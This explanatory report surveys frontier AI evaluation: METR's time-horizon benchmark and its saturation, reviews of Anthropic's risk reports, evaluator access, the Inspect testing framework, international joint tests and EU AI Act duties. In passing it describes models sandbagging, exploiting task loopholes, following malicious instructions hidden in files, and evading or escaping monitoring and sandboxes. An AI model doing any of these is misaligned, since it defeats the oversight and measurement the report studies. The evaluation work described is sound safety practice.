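METR (2026) announced an enlarged set of tasks in January 2026. The old set had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, too few to measure the strongest models well. Some tasks also had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model earn credit without doing the work. METR removed 15 tasks, revised 53 and added 73. It also moved its tests to Inspect, the British institute's software.

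| | March 2025 set | January 2026 set |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| GPT-5's time horizon | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

The extra tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise. The top of the plausible range for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But that precision lasted only about five weeks. By early March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's Ajeya Cotra described the benchmark as nearly saturated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). When a model completes almost every task, there are few failures to fit the curve to, and the 50% point lies beyond most of the tasks.

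METR's old chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026, and its next update came on 20 November. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra both came out in between, so METR replaced its outdated tasks too late to give the public a current chart for either launch.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

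That last result is a problem for the method, which needs people who can finish the tasks and a lot of their time. Having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work before anyone tested a model. METR had already resorted to estimates for 26 of the 31 longest tasks in its January set.

METR also tried tasks that no program can score. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

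### Whether an hour still means an hour

METR measures tasks by how many hours of human work they take, and an hour ought to mean the same thing whichever tasks METR uses. In principle, METR could replace every task and keep the same chart, whereas nobody can convert a score on one coding benchmark into a score on another.

METR's estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% between the first two task sets, although nobody had changed the model. If a law had applied to models with a horizon above three hours, GPT-5 would have been exempt in 2025 and covered in January 2026. METR thinks the added tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and it considers the better task set worth the shift. It tried to reduce the disruption by retesting older models on the new tasks, but it retested only 14 of 33, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others.

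The scale is also uneven within a single task set. Nguyen and Fithian used METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how hard each task is for AI. Difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both jumps are tenfold and look the same on the chart. They also see no reason to expect difficulty to follow a straight line for tasks longer than the present ones.

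The human timings are another weak point. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every alternative treatment of the timings. The horizons themselves were much less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to better engineers, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

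METR's figures for 2026 show the difficulty. The time horizon rose from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to 27 hours about nine months later, which implies a doubling time of nearly eight months, more than twice what METR reported in November. The mismatch mostly disappears if the true figure for Opus 4.6 was near 5.3 hours, the bottom of its range. Otherwise, an hour's work in the new task set is probably harder for models than in the old one. In January Cotra guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, then decided in March that this was much too low. The January guess now looks fairly accurate, but only if hours in the two task sets are comparable.

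The chart is therefore good evidence that horizons are growing quickly, but much weaker evidence that a particular model can do a particular number of hours' work. A research group can accept this weakness, but a regulator that wanted to write a number of hours into a rule would have the same problem Congress had with ozone.

### From setting tasks to checking arguments

METR's work for developers has moved away from scores. When METR tested GPT-5 before its 2025 release, it used AI to read the model's reasoning, which helped METR judge that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) adds that OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" of questions, which made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading.

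That October METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). In this kind of review, the developer makes the case for safety and METR checks whether the evidence supports it. METR also makes its own assessments. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

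Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded in May that it did not adequately support this claim. METR criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since, including results from its own tests.

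METR's review of Anthropic's next report, from August 2026, depended on seeing a private version. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said a speed-up above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

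The small difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered because Anthropic's safety framework had an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

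To discover the gap between the two versions, METR needed access to the private report and people able to redo the calculation. A harder set of tasks would not have revealed it. This is the best evidence that an evaluator can remain useful after its tests become obsolete. Tests are still necessary, though, and METR needed its own results to reach a verdict on the February report. In a separate study published alongside the August review, METR estimated how far progress at Anthropic had sped up and noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated.

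Reviews also tend to come late. METR tested GPT-5 before its release, but it published its review of the February report in May, about three months after Opus 4.6 came out. Its review of the August report appeared almost four months after the date of the models covered. Reviews this late can't affect the original decision to release a model, but they can still lead to corrections. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the February report. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems, also spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in how the company monitored its internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

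### What outside evaluators depend on

Outside evaluators can examine only what a developer agrees to show them. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. The paper proposes three levels of access.

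| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | "Black-box": send questions and read the answers | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | "Grey-box": also see some internal values, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | "White-box": see all the internal workings and train the model further | Comprehensive | Step changes in ability, or release decisions that depend on the result |

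Charnock and colleagues chose these levels to clarify a European code of practice, which calls for "appropriate" access from developers without defining the term. They argue that deeper access mainly prevents false negatives, in which a test misses a dangerous ability that the model has. Deeper access also raises the risk of leaks and takes up developers' staff time, but Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage both with methods that other industries already use.

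Outside evaluators get very different amounts of time to do their work. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests whether models deceive their overseers, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and interviewed about fifteen employees. An evaluator with only a week has little time to design a new test or repair a faulty one, so it has to arrive with tests that already work. This makes it far more vulnerable to saturation than an evaluator that can spend weeks reading internal documents.

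METR's arrangement is hard to place in the table because much of what it sees concerns the company rather than the inside of a model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". Six METR staff have company equipment, desks and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological threats, and the consulting company Accenture.

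The formal right to publish has improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but removed nothing. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that under the October terms, Anthropic can't block METR's conclusions but can still remove sensitive details.

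Anthropic used that power heavily in November. In its study of research speed, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. It had removed nothing from the October review, but Jurkovic and colleagues had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. The November team had seen far more private data, so there was more to remove. This deeper access made METR's judgement better informed but harder for anyone else to check.

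METR's financial dependence on AI companies is less obvious. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November study but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. METR says OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given it access and computing credit. Even with this support, METR may have to skip some models entirely because its capacity is limited, according to a note on its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

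### Outside auditors by 31 December

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Anthropic describes the relevant pledge as one to work with independent outside "auditors or evaluators". The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on several, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*:

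- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor "to monitor model safety", and announce a process for introducing internal controls, including checks that models don't enter computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls. Each will also aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance with the accord.

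The accord is non-binding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026). The terms announced so far do not settle who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor may see, whether it can publish, or what happens if it finds a problem. It is also unclear whether METR, which takes no fee from Anthropic, would count as an auditor Anthropic had "hired".

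The deadlines are also in an odd order. Companies must hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for their controls, and they write those standards themselves. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against rules the company didn't write, but an AI auditor appointed in December might have nothing comparable to apply.

Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, raised this problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* before the companies signed. Cotra argued that talk of auditing is premature because there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and developers don't make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Cotra wants companies to publish much more of the underlying evidence, so that outsiders can argue about it and standards can develop. However, METR's own study six weeks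 later was heavily redacted.

### Whether the role will last

METR is arguably more than a maker of benchmarks. It has used the same scale across three task sets, and developers increased its access in 2026 even after it publicly criticised their work. Five large companies have taken part in its pilot risk assessments. It also works with the British institute and advises the European AI Office, so it doesn't depend on a single developer's goodwill. The accord is weak, but it should increase demand for organisations with this kind of experience.

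SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company. Gyges cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also shares a building with some of those employees. One member of the team behind the November study had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

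The ties are a real weakness, but METR's published criticisms of Anthropic make it hard to argue that the ties have silenced it. Gyges' point about authority is harder to answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But a bank can't send its supervisors away, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. METR noted that it might lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. It had also started to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion, and METR could not insist on finishing it.

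## Shared software, methods and staff

When METR replaced its tasks in January 2026, it also moved them to Inspect, free testing software from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). A METR engineer has since called Inspect "absolutely central" to the group's evaluations, as quoted in UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. METR can keep replacing tasks while retaining the software and the people who know how to use it. Perhaps the lasting assets of any testing body are its people and tools, and it should expect to use up its test questions. Inspect is a good test of this idea because it is public and has been in use for more than two years.

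### How Inspect works

AISI released Inspect on 10 May 2024 under an open-source licence, so anyone can use and change it. In *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), the UK government said it hoped Inspect would lead to a consistent approach to safety testing around the world.

A test in Inspect combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer, plus a sandbox if the model has to act and not just answer. UK AISI's online guide, *Inspect*, gives a capture-the-flag exercise as an example. The dataset lists the challenges and their hidden flags. The solver is a loop in which the model reasons, runs a command, reads the result and repeats until it submits an answer. The scorer checks whether the flag appears in that answer. The commands run in the sandbox, which is isolated from the rest of the computer. In a simple quiz, the solver might be a single question to the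 model, and the scorer might be a second model that compares the first model's answer with the correct one.

| Part | In a capture-the-flag test | When the benchmark wears out |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Challenges and hidden flags | Somebody has to write a new one |
| Solver | Loop for running commands | Testers keep it and adjust it for new models |
| Scorer | Search for the flag | Testers keep it if the new tasks also end in a flag |
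| Sandbox | Isolated environment | Testers keep the isolation software but rebuild the target machines |

When testers replace a benchmark, they can keep most of the software. They lose the tasks and the measurements of how hard those tasks are, which are usually the most expensive part. With Inspect, a team doesn't have to rebuild the software that runs a test, but it still needs specialists to write hard tasks and people to attempt them to show how hard they are.

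Old benchmarks are also useful after they stop separating the best models. Inspect has a companion library, Inspect Evals, of more than 200 ready-made tests. *Inspect Evals*, a 2025 funding proposal by Arcadia Impact, which then managed the library, mentions that testers run the library's benchmarks before a testing exercise to check that they have set up a new model correctly. A saturated benchmark should suit this job well, because testers know roughly what a strong model ought to score.

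### Who adopted it

More than 50 people had contributed to Inspect by November 2024, according to AISI, and more than 240 by June 2026. Apollo Research switched to it in November 2024 after a three-month trial.

Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* acknowledges the drawbacks of the switch. Apollo would have less control over the design, might wait longer for new features, and could spend weeks moving its old tests to Inspect. But it had found it painful to convert its tests for partners who used different software, and it saw little sense in every team building its own secure sandbox. Apollo also valued the help of Inspect's developers, who often answered complex questions within minutes or hours and had many features ready the morning after Apollo asked for them.

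AISI's 2026 account quotes Apollo citing features that would have taken Apollo months to build. In 2024 Apollo described features it expected Inspect to gain, including secure sandboxes. It was relying on Inspect's team as much as on the software, and expected the team to maintain Inspect for at least a few years.

AISI also reports that other government institutions use Inspect. The US testing centre based its version of Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, on the copy in Inspect Evals.

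In June 2026 UK AISI published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the infrastructure a testing team needs. It has five layers. "Evaluate" covers the testing framework, "Isolate" covers ways to contain a model during a test, "Connect" covers managing and recording calls to AI companies' models, "Run" covers researchers' machines and data, and "Scale" covers the supercomputers needed to host the largest open-weight models. AISI suggests that organisations could use the playbook to build "their own AISI". This could save a new institute months, but it would still need experienced staff and AI companies willing to share unreleased models.

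### The international network's joint exercises

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. By early 2026 it had dropped "safety" from its name, as the US institute had, and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* attributes the change to a new focus on the science of evaluation.

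Members learn from each other mainly by running tests together. Singapore, Japan and the UK led an exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). In mid-2025 the network moved on to AI agents, in its largest exercise up to then. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from every member except the United States. The participants were more interested in how to run such tests than in the scores.

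Singapore led the half of the exercise that dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers prepared 156 tasks, mostly from public benchmarks, and translated them from English into eight languages. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful. Others hid a malicious instruction in a file that the agent had to read, or contained a trap, such as a list of tweets to post, one of which included a password. Two models attempted the tasks with simulated tools. Human annotators and two other models then judged whether the first two had behaved safely.

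One model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other 23%. In the earlier exercise, which used conversations, the best rates reached about 99%. The gap probably exaggerates the danger, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or using its tools badly.

A model can also appear cautious because it lacks ability. One model protected sensitive information better in Farsi than in English, and the scores alone would have suggested that it was safer in Farsi. The Canadian team examined the runs and concluded that the model was less able to follow malicious instructions in Farsi, and no more aware of the risk. They expect models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

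The judge models disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and they were usually more lenient. One judge model detected that an agent had started a harmful task but still recorded an "outright refusal".

AISI led the other half, on hacking. Testers from Britain, the EU and Australia ran two open-weight models on Cybench and on InterCode, an easier set of 79 tasks, then changed one setting at a time. Rewording the instructions made no significant difference. Agents that lost their tool for running Python often ran Python from the command line instead. Raising the randomness of the output hurt one model's performance but not the other's, though the report's closing summary swaps the two. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes.

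That last finding was soon out of date, since Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens by April 2026. But Seah and colleagues had warned that stronger models might need more tokens. Their advice to test several token limits beforehand, to find where extra tokens stop helping, still holds.

Gaps in the joint exercise led Singapore and South Korea to run a follow-up on data leaks, with more realistic tasks in settings such as customer service (Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*).

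### What the members agree on

By early 2026 the members had agreed on eight principles. Most are ordinary good science: deciding what a test is for before running it, describing the methods well enough for others to repeat them, checking the results for faults and reporting the uncertainty. The members also want headline findings that policymakers can understand, and tests that cover different languages and cultures.

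The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first detailed guidance, *Best Practice*. The guidance is for outside evaluators and builds on a draft guide from NIST, the parent agency of the US testing centre. American methods have therefore kept spreading through the network despite the centre's changes of leadership. Under the guidance, evaluators should label each version of a test, keep full records of every run, and check AI judges against human ones.

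The guidance, however, covers only automatically graded tests that already exist. It leaves out building new tests, interpreting results, testing safeguards, and measuring how much a model helps a human user. It mentions agents but refers readers elsewhere for most of the detail. Evaluators who follow it will check whether a benchmark is saturated but get no help replacing one that is, which is a large gap for anyone testing a frontier model before release.

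Five questions remained open in early 2026:

- whether every test should start from a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm
- what to do first when time and money are short
- which findings to keep secret
- how flexible report templates should be
- how to test a whole AI product and not just the model inside it

Three members have since published proposals, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Canada argued for maximum transparency, except for details that could help an attacker, such as biological or cyber test data. France advised evaluators to ask which decision their work will inform and which results would change it. Singapore wrote about testing complete products. The network plans to turn to agents next.

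Neither the principles nor the guidance specifies a test result that should delay a release. This probably made agreement easier, since an American administration that opposes "burdensome" regulation abroad can accept advice on keeping records. It also means the network can preserve good testing practice without giving the results any more influence over releases.

### Skills that carry over

By October 2024, AI Security Institute staff could describe their evaluation team as one of the largest in the world, even though the institute paid less than AI companies.

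Such staff know how to draw out a model's full ability by trying different instructions and settings until the model does as well as it can. If they make these adjustments on the same questions they use for the final score, the score will be too high. The network's guidance therefore suggests dividing a benchmark into two to five questions for exploring, 70–80% for adjusting, and 20–30% for the final score.

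The procedure works for any benchmark, but applying it takes judgement. On Cybench, 20–30% would be only 8 to 12 tasks, so one more success would raise the score on them by about ten percentage points. The guidance calls the percentages a rule of thumb because the number of questions in each part matters more. The problem of having too few tasks is worse for the best new tests, which tend to have few, very long ones.

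Experienced testers also read transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did. One model in the joint exercise ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but giving it more tokens barely helped. The transcripts showed that it was stuck, restating nearly the same plan from one step to the next in more than half of all its attempts.

Transcripts also reveal faults in the test. The instructions for one InterCode task called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of one model's ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of test environment faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The models could have solved those tasks by another route, so the faults don't fully explain the failures.

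Both skills remain useful when a testing body moves to a new kind of test. AISI's work on the simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, drew on what its staff had learned about the limitations of capture-the-flag tests, as a staff member explained in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. Someone who had never run the older tests would have had to rediscover those limitations.

Testing institutions do lose staff. JJ Allaire created Inspect and led its development at AISI, and had founded Meridian Labs by June 2026. Jay Bailey, a founding member of AISI, worked there as a research engineer for about a year and a half, then joined Arcadia Impact to lead the technical work on Inspect Evals. AISI still benefited from both, because Meridian Labs now develops Inspect with it and AISI staff use Inspect Evals. It would have benefited much less if either had left to build products at an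 AI company.

### How shared tools fail

Inspect needs constant upkeep. UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026) dates that version to 20 May and still labels it a beta. By 23 November, Inspect Evals required version 0.3.285 or later, an average of about one new version number every three days. Some tests also stopped working when the company Hugging Face updated software that many of them relied on. Arcadia Impact warned that such changes can also make a test behave differently without anyone noticing.

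This work has been hard to fund. In autumn 2025 Arcadia Impact asked AISI to fund the equivalent of three full-time staff for Inspect Evals, up from one and a half. AISI funded 1.2 because of budget limits and a new tax requirement. Arcadia expected to have about two-thirds of the engineering time it needed to answer most bug reports and code submissions promptly, and asked donors for $50,000 to cover three months. Donors provided the money, a small sum compared with the millions of dollars an ambitious new benchmark can cost.

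Generality Labs, a London non-profit, has since taken over maintenance of the library, according to its *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). It now accepts code only from people it has approved in advance, though others can report a problem and upload records that demonstrate it. The restriction should make quality easier to control, but it also means losing some of the unpaid work that built the library.

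Sandboxes become outdated in a more dangerous way because, as AISI acknowledges, stronger models need tighter isolation. But good isolation software isn't enough by itself. In AISI's July 2026 incident, about a month after the Playbook came out, staff had deliberately given the agents internet access.

A fault in a shared tool can also affect everyone who uses it. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, warn that their library could become a single point of failure, or create a "monoculture" in which everyone overlooks the same abilities. The US centre took its Cybench code from Inspect Evals, and the British, European and Australian testers then used the American version in the joint exercise. A mistake in the original code could have affected all four governments' results, and their agreement would have seemed to confirm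 those results.

The maintainers check for mistakes by running strong models on part of each new test and investigating if the score differs from the published one by more than five percentage points. To save money, they often use only 10–20% of the questions or stop at $100. The comparison also can't reveal faults in the original test. In September 2025, six AISI staff and two from the US centre gave the maintainers detailed feedback. Some users were repeating the quality checks because they did not trust the code, which wastes much of the effort that sharing is supposed to save.

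Default settings can cause trouble too. One of Inspect's standard scorers uses a model to grade answers, and unless the tester names another model, the model being tested grades its own answers. An experienced tester will change this default, but a beginner may not notice it.

Separate software for every institute would probably be worse, since each program would have its own faults and fewer people looking for them. A sensible compromise is to share the tools but have a second team rebuild any test that a release decision depends on. The network already has some variety, as Singapore ran its half of the joint exercise on a different testing framework, Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI).

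### If AI builds the tests

AI is already taking over some of this work. Inspect has an add-on that teaches coding agents to monitor tests, read the records and analyse the results. The network's guidance allows AI to read transcripts, provided that people check its work on a representative sample.

Designing a test still seems to need human experts, since METR failed to get useful designs from models. AI judges also performed poorly in the joint exercise, but this is weaker evidence because those models date from 2025 or earlier.

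If models learn to design good tests, skilled staff will be less valuable. Everyone could replace worn-out benchmarks more cheaply, but developers would gain most, since they have the newest models and the most computing power. A testing body could no longer rely on knowing more about testing than the companies do. It would still need people to choose what to test and to check the AI's work, because a developer whose model writes the tests has an interest in the results.

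## Laws that require testing without naming the tests

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models they offer in Europe, without specifying which tests to use. A related California law took effect in January 2026, and New York's is due to take effect in January 2027. Members of the US Congress have put forward three proposals for a federal law.

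### What Europe requires

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable or so widely used that they could do serious harm across the EU. *Article 55* requires developers to evaluate these models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". As part of the evaluation, they must conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Developers must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack.

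Tests are difficult to keep both "standardised" and "state of the art", because agreeing on a standard takes years, while a hard test such as Zero Energy can become easy between one model and the next. The Act deals with this by leaving the detail to other documents. Until Europe has official standards for these evaluations, developers can rely on a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025.

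The Code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can show compliance with the Act in other ways. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Code's safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

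The safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control over a model, and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They run a full assessment before release, lighter tests at points they choose during development, and further checks once the model is in use. The chapter mentions many kinds of test, from question sets to studies of how much a model helps people, but it lets developers choose the particular tests.

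Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories will often need methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A developer can therefore keep using an old test as long as its model clearly fails it. Once a model passes that test, as Mythos Preview did with The Last Ones, its developer needs better evidence. The duty becomes more demanding as models improve, without anyone amending the Act or the Code.

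The rule assumes that a better test exists. If models have saturated every cyber test, the best of those tests is still the state of the art, and a developer that runs it can claim to have followed the wording. The Code also requires evaluations to be scientifically rigorous and to reflect what a model could do outside the test. That gives the Commission grounds to object, but it would have to show that the test was scientifically inadequate, which is harder than showing that a model missed a required score.

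The Code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess a model and to give them adequate access, which can include the model's internal workings and a version with few safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A developer can skip the outside assessment if it has made reasonable efforts to find a qualified evaluator and failed. METR already has too little capacity to test every model, so a shortage of evaluators would weaken this requirement.

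A developer can also skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied with the Code. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki explains that this comparison rests partly on benchmark scores. If an old model and a new one both score 98% on a hacking test, their scores look comparable even if the new model is far more dangerous. The exemption is therefore easiest to claim when benchmarks no longer measure the differences between models, though a saturated benchmark would not be enough by itself.

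An early draft was firmer. It called for independent experts, such as the Commission's AI Office and outside evaluators, to test systemic-risk models before release, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models*.

### Who decides whether a test is good enough

The developer makes the first judgement. Around the time of release, it sends a report on the model's risks and tests to the AI Office, which enforces these rules, but it doesn't have to wait for approval. The AI Office can then disagree, and it can demand documents, evaluate the model itself and order the developer to correct problems (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), whichever is higher. Developers can challenge a fine in the EU's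 Court of Justice, so judges may one day have to decide what a state-of-the-art test is.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models. Mätzler adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office has opened complaint and whistleblower channels and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. More than 30 developers received requests, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026).

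On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said developers should get their advanced models under control. He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). So far, the public record of enforcement consists mostly of questions and warnings like these.

The AI Office may struggle to go much further. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about one for each developer that received a request, though only some of those developers have systemic-risk models. The office can read what developers send and question weak tests, but it can hardly repeat most of the tests itself. It also depends on developers to disclose incidents. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament,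 complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's Hugging Face breach from a company blog post.

Even so, the AI Office, unlike the British institute, has a legal right to examine models, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses access.

That right is weakest before a model is released. The Act covers models on the European market but excludes those used only for research, development or prototyping before release, according to the IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. The Hugging Face breach involved an unreleased model, and Huxiu argues that lawyers could dispute whether the Act's testing duties applied to it.

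The gap is narrower than it looks, though, because Article 55 tells developers to assess risks that stem from a model's development, so the AI Office could ask about that stage once the model is on the market. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) suggests that a systemic-risk model may also count as being on the market if its developer builds it into a system for its own staff. The hardest case is a model that escapes from a test and is never released.

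### Which models the laws cover

Lawmakers do use numbers to decide which developers a testing duty applies to. The main one is training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. The EU presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations.

Engineers often estimate training compute with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵, which exceeds the threshold.

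Compute has a big advantage over a test score, because a developer can calculate it before the model exists and no model can saturate it. But a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in two opposite ways. As chips become cheaper, more companies can afford 10²⁵ operations, so the law gradually covers models that are nowhere near the frontier. Better training methods also produce the same abilities with less compute, so dangerous models can fall below the threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, then after two years a developer could match a model that had needed 10²⁶ operations with about 1.1 × 10²⁵.

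Europe has ways to correct for both. The Commission can change the threshold without a new Act, and a developer above it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
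- training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations of its abilities
- its reach in the European market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- its number of registered end-users

These criteria are meant to identify models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. That standard rises as the best models improve, so it should not need frequent revision. But a saturated benchmark can't show which models match the best, because all the leading models look equally advanced on it. User numbers don't have this problem, but they show how far harm could spread, not whether the model is dangerous, and nobody knows them before release.

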